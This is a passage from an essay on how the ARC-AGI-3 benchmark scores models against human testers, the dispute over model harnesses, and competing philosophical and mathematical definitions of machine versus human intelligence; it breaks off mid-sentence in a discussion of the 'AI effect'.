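The foundation brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and had ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's report that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

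A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with these people. For each level, the foundation ranks everyone who finished by their number of actions and takes the person in the middle, or just above the middle, as the baseline. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the model uses $a$, the score for the level is

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a run when the model has used five times the human median number of actions. Later levels count for more. The table shows the scoring for an invented game with five levels.

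| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Did not finish | 0 |

The weighted average is (0.25 + 2 + 1.92 + 1) / 15, or about 34%. The model completed four of the five levels, one of them as efficiently as the baseline, so a score of 34% can reflect quite competent play. A game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so a model cannot make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others.

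The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level, so it is higher than an average person's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of Chollet's formula. Counting actions is a reasonable way to measure experience within a game, but the score does not account for priors. Although the designers try to make acquired knowledge useless, someone who has played hundreds of video games will still guess quickly that the keys move something and that walls block it. A language model has been trained on text about thousands of games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test built on human priors should not be used on systems with knowledge beyond those priors, and on a strict reading this excludes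 every language model from such a test.

The score also ignores cost, and by that measure people were still much more efficient. The best run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so a person cost roughly $20 per game.

### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

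When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still below 1% when ARC Prize studied 160 of their games. Small programs built for the contest had done better a year earlier, in a trial of an early version of the test. The winner scored 12.58% by learning to predict which actions would change the screen and trying those, which is closer to an organised search than to working out the game.

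Scores rose quickly from July. The table gives results on the private games. The standard harness keeps only the model's written notes from one move to the next, while the other kind of harness also keeps its reasoning.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
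| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Those people were also seeing the games for the first time, so this is a direct comparison of how fast each learned. They were ordinary members of the public with a single attempt, and keen players of puzzle games might well have done better.

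In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for $48,090 at a medium setting. The highest setting cost less because more reasoning before each move led to fewer moves, and so to fewer calls to the model. Within the game, this is the opposite of brute force. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

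ARC Prize published its full-year results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was the first model to reach 100%.

### The dispute over the harness

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes entirely from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize had expected arguments about this. People who know the games can build their own understanding into a harness, and the score then partly measures that understanding. The foundation showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In a less extreme case, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore decided to give every model the same bare interface, reasoning that a general intelligence should not need help designed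 for the task.

In July, OpenAI replied that the bare interface handicapped the model. After every move, the interface discarded the private reasoning behind it, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not its plans. The interface also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, which is room for only about 40 screens at one character per cell. When OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

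Some reports then compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% and concluded that OpenAI was ahead. The comparison was unfair because OpenAI's figure was for the easier public games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that he objects to a harness made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that all the company's customers can use. He thought companies could use different settings if they clearly reported them and the cost.

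*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that made the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. With Claude models, it reached 99% on the public games. The team also used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The harness is useful engineering, but its score is weaker evidence of how the model alone would handle something new.

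Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had proposed in July, but gives no advice about the games. A person who forgot all their thinking after each move and had only a few notes would also learn slowly, and we wouldn't conclude that they lacked intelligence. So 99.9% is probably the better estimate of how well Astra can learn these games, while 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with notes alone, so a model can also do well that way.

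*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Astra, with its reasoning setting at "none", still scored 96.7% in the harness that preserves its state, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Constantin notes that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for less than two months. She adds that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch. ARC Prize ran both of the Astra tests itself.

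### What the results change

Astra learned each of the 55 private games in ARC-AGI-3 while playing it, using the same network that writes software and solves mathematical problems. Nobody built it for those games, told it their rules or trained a new network for each. The results are evidence against a common objection to reading anything into victories at games, which is that machines master only the games their developers built them for. That was true of Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Libratus. In 2019 Chollet thought that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise strongly, but said that high skill alone could not show it. He was asking for the kind of evidence that a test of unfamiliar games provides.

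OpenAI might still have trained Astra on many games of the same general type. The public games and earlier trial versions gave every company examples to copy, and ARC Prize believes something similar happened with the older puzzles. The annual competition shows how much preparation can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built for the contest from a freely available language model. The agent tries short sequences of moves to test its guesses about the rules, and keeps files of what it has confirmed and ruled out. Running on a single graphics card without internet access, it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the winning team scored 72.56% on the final private games.

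Developers prepared those entries for this kind of test, so the entries alone would be poor evidence of broad ability. But preparing for a kind of game is different from preparing for a particular game, and human players also get better at puzzle games in general by playing a lot of them. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, so even a well-prepared model has to work out new rules. At most, training on similar games would limit what Astra's results show to quick learning within one broad family of games.

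The case for reading more into these results rests on what else the models can do. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. Astra also scores very highly at mathematics and ordinary computer work. If a system does well at several largely unrelated things and then quickly learns dozens of games it has never seen, a broad ability to learn is a much simpler explanation than a separate trick for each result. In ARC Prize's December report, by Faisal's account, the organisers see the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations as drawing on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

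Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had claimed at the launch that Astra was AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disagreed the same day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive and is pleased that Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. But he does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He calls these first impressions very tentative.

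GPT-6.2 Astra's later score of 100% does not settle Marcus's question, because these games also have closed rules, even though the player has to discover them. Nothing happens until the player moves. There are at most seven kinds of action, an easy first level teaches the basics, and the game makes it clear when a level is complete. Most importantly, the player can be sure that a solution exists and that ordinary people have found it, usually within 20 minutes. Someone who takes over a failing business has none of these advantages. The problem may have no solution, the results of a decision may take a year to appear, and by then a competitor may have changed the situation.

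These differences don't show that Astra would fail at running the business. Exploring, forming a guess and testing it with little effort are useful there too, and a system that does them well in small worlds has a better chance in large ones than a chess program. We can find out how much better only by testing it on open-ended work. ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

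## What "smarter" can mean when people and AI are compared

Stockfish plays better chess than any person, and GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person needed. Whether either is smarter than people depends partly on which of several reasonable meanings of "smarter" we use. An adult is usually smarter than a toddler in all of these senses, but a machine can be smarter than a person in one sense and not in another, because the two are good at such different things.

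### Better at everything

In the strictest sense, A is smarter than B if A is at least as good at every task and better at some. If $s_A(t)$ is A's score at task $t$, this means

$$s_A(t) \ge s_B(t)\ \text{for every task } t, \quad \text{and} \quad s_A(t) > s_B(t)\ \text{for at least one}$$

Giving some tasks more weight than others could never reverse such a ranking, but it leaves most pairs unranked. Stockfish beats everyone at chess but cannot write a letter, so by this test it is neither smarter nor less smart than anyone who can. The best language models of late 2026 prove theorems that almost nobody else could, but people are still better at tying shoelaces, and grandmasters still beat general models at chess. The test also fails to rank most pairs of people, including Garry Kasparov and Lee Sedol.

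If being smarter means doing better at every task that a computer could set, nobody is smarter than anybody else. Leike and Hutter (2015) give a short proof in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. If two agents behave differently, there is a first point at which they would choose different actions. One possible environment gives full reward forever to any agent that takes the first agent's action at that point, and nothing to any other. Another environment does the opposite, so each agent does better than the other somewhere.

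So we have to restrict the list of tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does this when he defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Stockfish fails this test. A language model comes much closer, but how close depends on which domains are of interest and how many exceptions "virtually" allows.

### A weighted average

An average can rank any two test-takers, however different their strengths. In this invented example, a model and a person take three tests, each scored out of 100.

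| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Programming | 90 | 70 |
| Running a long project | 40 | 85 |
| Average with equal weights | 75 | 71.7 |
| Average with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 61 | 77 |
| Geometric mean | 69.9 | 70.9 |

The model is smarter if mathematics, programming and running a project are weighted equally, but the person is smarter by a wide margin if running a project counts for 60% of the total. If mathematics and programming share the remaining weight equally, the ranking changes when the project's weight passes about 38%, not far above the one third it has under equal weights.

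The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. It gives the tests equal weight but lowers the result when one score is very weak, which here puts the person slightly ahead. The geometric mean makes sense if the skills depend on one another. A programmer who cannot keep a project going may never finish a program, however good each piece of code is. An ordinary average makes more sense if each task is a separate job that someone else could take over.

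The choice of weights matters much less for a chess engine than for a language model. Suppose Stockfish scores 100 at chess and 0 at everything else, while a person scores 5 at chess and averages 60 elsewhere. Stockfish gets the higher overall score only if chess makes up more than about 39% of intelligence, and hardly anyone would give it that much weight. A language model does well at many things, so much smaller changes in the weights can change its ranking.

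The choice of tests matters as well as the weights. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes an index that gives each AI model a single score. When it replaced some of the tests with harder ones, the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat, although the models were no worse than before. The company had a good reason for the change, which was to leave room for improvement, but what a score of 50 means on such an index depends on the tests used.

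### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to set the weights by a mathematical rule. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure for an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

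Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, but its fifth value is 58. Test designers mark 58 as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents that usually choose the simpler rule score higher.

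By this measure, Deep Blue has very little intelligence. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add less than $10^{-301}$ to the score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It takes the action the table rates highest 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Unlike Deep Blue, this program can learn a simple pattern in almost any environment, though it would be hopeless at chess.

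Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and most environments in $E$ are nothing like the world we live in. Nobody knows how a late-2026 language model would score either, because no procedure can calculate $K$ for every environment. A tester could estimate the score by generating random programs and using them as environments. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a little like these random environments, although people designed them for people to solve.

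### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a chosen "reference machine", which works like a programming language. If that language had one short command for chess, chess would count as a very simple environment.

Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and chess. A maze learner has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 at chess, while a chess engine has 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 at chess. In one language, the maze takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 8. In another, these lengths are swapped.

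| Language | Weight of the maze | Weight of chess | Maze learner's score | Chess engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/32 | 1/256 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| Second | 1/256 | 1/32 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted. They describe an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none at all. If that environment gets 99.9% of the weight, an agent scores above 0.999 if its first action is the right one and below 0.001 if it isn't, whatever it does afterwards.

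They used a related method to prove that any strategy a computer can carry out, including Stockfish's or even doing nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for machines that other machines could imitate with short programs, but the averages he needed turned out not to exist. Requiring instead that the machine be easy to translate into some standard machine and back would still leave someone to choose the standard.

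This result weakens the verdict on Deep Blue less than it may seem to. In any ordinary programming language, chess is one environment among a huge number, many of them much simpler, so a program that can only play chess will score badly. The choice of language matters more when comparing two broadly able agents with different strengths, such as a language model and a person.

### Levels of breadth and depth

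In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed assessing an AI system's performance and generality separately. Performance, or depth, is how the system compares with people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks at which it reaches a chosen standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the upper performance levels for general AI systems. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The same labels apply to narrow systems, which are compared with people only on their own task. AlphaGo was a virtuoso narrow AI, while the general systems of about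 2024 were only "emerging", the level below competent.

Stockfish is superhuman and narrow by these definitions, which seems right. A late-2026 language model is harder to place. It is well past the 99th percentile at mathematics, but the general levels depend on performance at most tasks. Its level also depends on who counts as skilled. In October 2026 the best general models played chess like strong club players, which puts them near the top of everyone who knows the rules but near the bottom of professionals.

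Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues treat each system as either narrow or general, and suggested five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). This is an improvement, because a model that writes software and proves theorems but cannot manage a warehouse is neither as narrow as Stockfish nor as broad as a person. But someone still has to decide what counts as one task, since "playing board games" could be one task or many.

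### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its test tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which sorts the abilities that human mental tests measure into broad groups. The test covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

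| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Stockfish would score about zero, since it cannot attempt the tests. No late-2026 model has an official score. Hendrycks and colleagues still list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its AI figures from this table.

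A new total would probably be higher, but the famous proofs of 2026 would not raise it, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Most of the points it lacked were for memory, vision and speed. The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient adult, so the definition can show whether a system has matched people in every area, but not how far it has surpassed them in any.

The choice of domains also affects the result. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a version of the theory that lists 16 broad abilities. They left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and bodily movement, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. That is reasonable, but including those six would have given both models lower scores.

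GPT-5 scores zero on keeping new information after a conversation ends. Adding up the domain scores hides how serious this is. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still earn nine points from its speed. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

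Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals with other kinds of average, using

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. It becomes the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1.

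| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($p = 1$) | 27 | 58 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric ($p = 0$) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic ($p = -1$) | 0 | 0 |

(Fourati's domain scores for GPT-5 add up to one point more than those in the table above.) The same model can therefore be more than halfway to AGI or far from it, depending on which average is used. The figure of 16 is especially sensitive to scores of zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5 would have scored 39. Raising the memory storage score from 0 to 30% would raise the ordinary average only from 58 to 61, but the geometric mean from 16 to 55.

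Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5. He notes that this is close to the 10 to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests may not measure the same thing. His better argument is that human abilities depend on one another. People cannot reason well about something they forget halfway through, so a very low score for memory should count heavily.

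A Google DeepMind team that includes Morris and Legg proposes testing AI systems on ten faculties without combining the results into a total score (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). The faculties include attention, learning, awareness of one's own thinking and social understanding. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same private tests, and the team would report what percentage of the adults the system beats at each faculty. So far this is only a plan, illustrated with made-up profiles, and the team says several of the faculties lack good tests.

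Beating the median at all ten faculties would be harder than it sounds. Scores on different mental tests typically correlate at nearly 0.5. If scores on the ten faculties did too, and followed bell curves, only one person in eleven would be above the median at all ten. A system that managed this would be more evenly able than most people, even if it excelled at none of them.

Anyone using either scheme must also decide what counts as part of the system. A model can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a long record of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides a weakness, and say it does not scale to tasks that take weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that, awkwardly, a model then counts as more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent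 when handed a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, are an example.

Covering many domains is also different from coping with something new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires breadth across domains but not transfer to unfamiliar conditions, so a system could in principle pass by preparing for each domain separately. Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency was meant to rule out passing this way.

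### Time, energy and data

If two students solve the same problems, but one needs a minute and the other needs a week, most people would call the first one smarter. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not take speed into account. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, note that it gives the same score to two agents that choose the same actions, even if one would take for ever to choose.

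Schaul and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same time limit and comparing what each achieves within it, as chess tournaments do. They recommend this because the simplest correction, dividing the reward by the time used, can rank a random agent far above a careful one. Suppose a careful agent earns 0.9 in 100 seconds, and one that presses buttons at random earns 0.05 in a thousandth of a second. The careful agent earns 0.009 per second and the random one earns 50.

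With equal time on the clock, Stockfish beats every human player. A chess program can also use less energy than its opponent during the game. It can beat the world champion while running on a phone that uses a few watts, and the human brain uses about 20. This comparison leaves out the energy used to develop the program and the energy the champion used while learning to play.

Whether a language model is faster or cheaper than a person depends on the task. It can draft a long contract in minutes, while a lawyer may need a day. But the best run of GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games cost about 17 times as much per game as a human tester. Burnell and colleagues consider speed important but leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Moving a model to faster chips makes it more useful, but not obviously smarter.

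People have usually needed far less data than machines to learn. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, write that the best game-playing and image-recognition systems often needed many times more experience or built-in knowledge than people or even other animals. They mention Atari programs that mastered a game but did no better than chance when the task within that game changed. If "smarter" means learning from less data, AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess count against it.

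A language model has seen far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it compares badly with people if all of that text counts as practice. If only experience within a new task counts, GPT-6 Astra did better than most people on the unfamiliar games. Neither way of counting is clearly wrong. People also inherit a great deal from evolution, and we do not normally count that as practice.

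### The dispute over a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to look for the right scale. If someone listed every kind of mental task, assigned weights and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, someone else could always build an equally plausible model that gives a very different number. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of intelligence in terms of goals and environments, but they see no correct way to count or weigh these.

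They also argue that we compare intelligence using tasks that suit us. People cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea. A dolphin that judged us by our performance there would consider us unintelligent. It would be similarly unfair to conclude that a driverless car lacked intelligence because it did badly in a chess tournament.

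We may have good reasons to give some tasks more weight than others. Someone who asks whether AI is smarter than people usually wants to know whether it could do their job, make discoveries or outmanoeuvre a government, and echolocation has little to do with any of those. These reasons support a different scale for each purpose, so a hospital and a software company could both be right to rank the same model differently.

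Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, denies that even people have general intelligence. In December 2025, when he was leaving Meta, he called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"...* reports. LeCun argues that people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve. He says that a person with enough paper and time could in principle carry out any computation, but that people are so inefficient at most computations that a cheap machine can beat them at chess, for example.

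LeCun supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{2^{1,000,000}}$ ways to sort the possible signals into two classes. A brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each described by 32 bits, could have at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ wirings. So the brain can learn only a vanishingly small share of those ways of sorting signals.

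The calculation is correct, but no machine that could fit in the universe would do noticeably better. Nearly all of those ways of sorting have no pattern and can be described only by listing the answer for every signal. Legg and Hutter left out environments that no computer could describe, partly because most of them have so little structure to learn. The relevant test is how people do on problems with some structure, and they can handle an impressive range of those.

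That was close to Hassabis's reply. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning the ability to do everything. Brains, he said, are "in fact extremely general", according to The Decoder, because with enough time, memory and data they could in theory learn anything that a computer can compute. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess, science and jumbo jets with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering. No chess engine has invented a game. The argument from invention is better than the theoretical one, since LeCun had already accepted that people can compute anything if efficiency does not matter.

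Much of this dispute is about the word "general", as LeCun acknowledged. Both men would agree that people can learn a far wider range of things than Stockfish can, and that people solve many problems badly.

In a 2026 paper, Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues criticise some definitions of AGI because they refer only to human abilities and so are not really general, and others because nobody could measure whether a system met them. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and could also learn to do useful things that people cannot. On this view, a specialised machine is not inferior, provided it can quickly learn a new speciality.

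If we judge intelligence by adaptability, Stockfish has almost none, while a late-2026 language model has a good deal, since it can learn a new game as it plays. But someone still has to decide how much each task counts, because a system might adapt quickly to new puzzles and slowly to a new workplace.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. Their best argument is that these models meet the standard we apply to people. We credit people with general intelligence because of what they can do across many subjects, without requiring them to be perfect, know everything or be good at every task. They also argue that a system can have general intelligence without thinking as people do.

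Hassabis disagreed. At Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). He was using a stricter standard that requires a system to have all the mental abilities people have, so one large gap is enough to fail. He also spoke before the models of late 2026 learned unfamiliar games quickly and proved famous theorems, so his remark is poor evidence about them. A defender of the strict standard could still say that a model that does not retain what it learns from its work lacks something nearly every person has. Chen and his colleagues could answer that we would not deny general intelligence to a person with severe amnesia.

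Questions of this kind concern a threshold, and passing it would not make a system smarter than people. A ten-year-old has general intelligence too.

### Rough rankings without an exact scale

Critics of a single scale have to account for most people's confidence that a person is smarter than a mouse. A mouse is better at following a scent and finding its way through a wall in the dark. But we could rank the mouse as smarter only by giving such skills nearly all the weight and ignoring language, planning, toolmaking and almost everything else. A ranking can therefore be sound even if no exact scale exists, as long as all reasonable ways of weighing the tasks agree on it.

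Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", although they do not use this to rank them by intelligence. The same reasoning supports ranking people above Stockfish, unless the ranking gives chess an absurdly large share of the weight.

Whether a language model or a person comes out ahead can depend on which reasonable weights are used. In the example with three tests, suppose each test can have any weight from 20 to 50%. The model, with scores of 95, 90 and 40, can finish anywhere from 14.5 points ahead of the person to 9.5 points behind. If the model scored 65 instead of 40 on running a project, it would be ahead under all of these weightings, even though the person, at 85, would still be much better at that.

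## Whether critics redefine intelligence each time a machine succeeds

If "smarter" has several reasonable meanings, a critic can nearly always find one by which people are still smarter than machines. Many AI researchers suspect that critics do this after every success, treating a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it and then deciding that it never was one. If that happened with chess, Go and poker, the objections to drawing broad conclusions from those victories may be excuses.

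### Shannon's dilemma and the AI effect

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the problem before any electronic computer had played a game of chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) recommended chess as a first project partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor too hard. He also noted that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, so a good chess machine would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to restrict our concept of thinking further. His word "further" suggests he thought people had already narrowed the concept.

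Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called it an "odd paradox" that a problem stops counting as evidence of intelligence once a machine solves it. Researchers call this the AI effect. Hofstadter's 1979 book includes a well-known version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, and Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, repeats a joke among researchers that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". Schaul and colleagues list arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as signs of intelligence that fell out of use once machines outperformed people.

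The charge against the critics has four premises:

1. Before a machine could do a certain task, people took skill at it as evidence of intelligence.
2. A machine then did the task better than people.
3. People stopped taking skill at the task as evidence of intelligence.
4. Nothing relevant had changed except that a machine had succeeded.

Conclusion: people would raise the standard after any success, so their denials tell us nothing about machines.

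Drew McDermott's *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* did much to strengthen the charge that critics redefine intelligence each time a machine succeeds. Commentators were saying that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it only searched "blindly". McDermott replied that any truly intelligent computer would look just as blind up close, because an explanation of intelligence has to build it from small steps that are not themselves intelligent. He imagined a grandmaster who unconsciously compares each position with 10,000 remembered ones. We would call this insight, because the right memory simply occurs to the player. If a computer did the same, we would see it work through all 10,000 and be much less impressed. Dismissing a machine just because we know how it works would rule out every possible machine, and the same reasoning would require us to think less of people each time neuroscientists learn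 something new about the brain.

### Where the charge goes wrong

In the first and third premises, "people" often refers to different groups. Simon, who had expected so much of a chess machine in the 1950s, still said in 1996 that Deep Blue was thinking. Searle dismissed Deep Blue's chess, but he had never accepted that a program could think. Public opinion can appear to shift when one group goes quiet and another starts talking, even if no one changes their mind.

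Some people also change their minds in the machine's favour. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, and its developers estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee Sedol had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but said this move convinced him that it was creative.

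The fourth premise is false for Deep Blue. People learned that a machine had won, but they also learned how it had won and that it could do nothing else. This is good evidence about chess. As an invented example, suppose that someone in 1990 is 80% sure that mastering chess takes broad ability in any player, human or not. A program then becomes champion and appears to have no other abilities. If the belief is true, such a program should almost never appear, say with a probability of 0.05 to allow for abilities that observers have missed. If the belief is false, the probability might be 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the person's confidence should fall to

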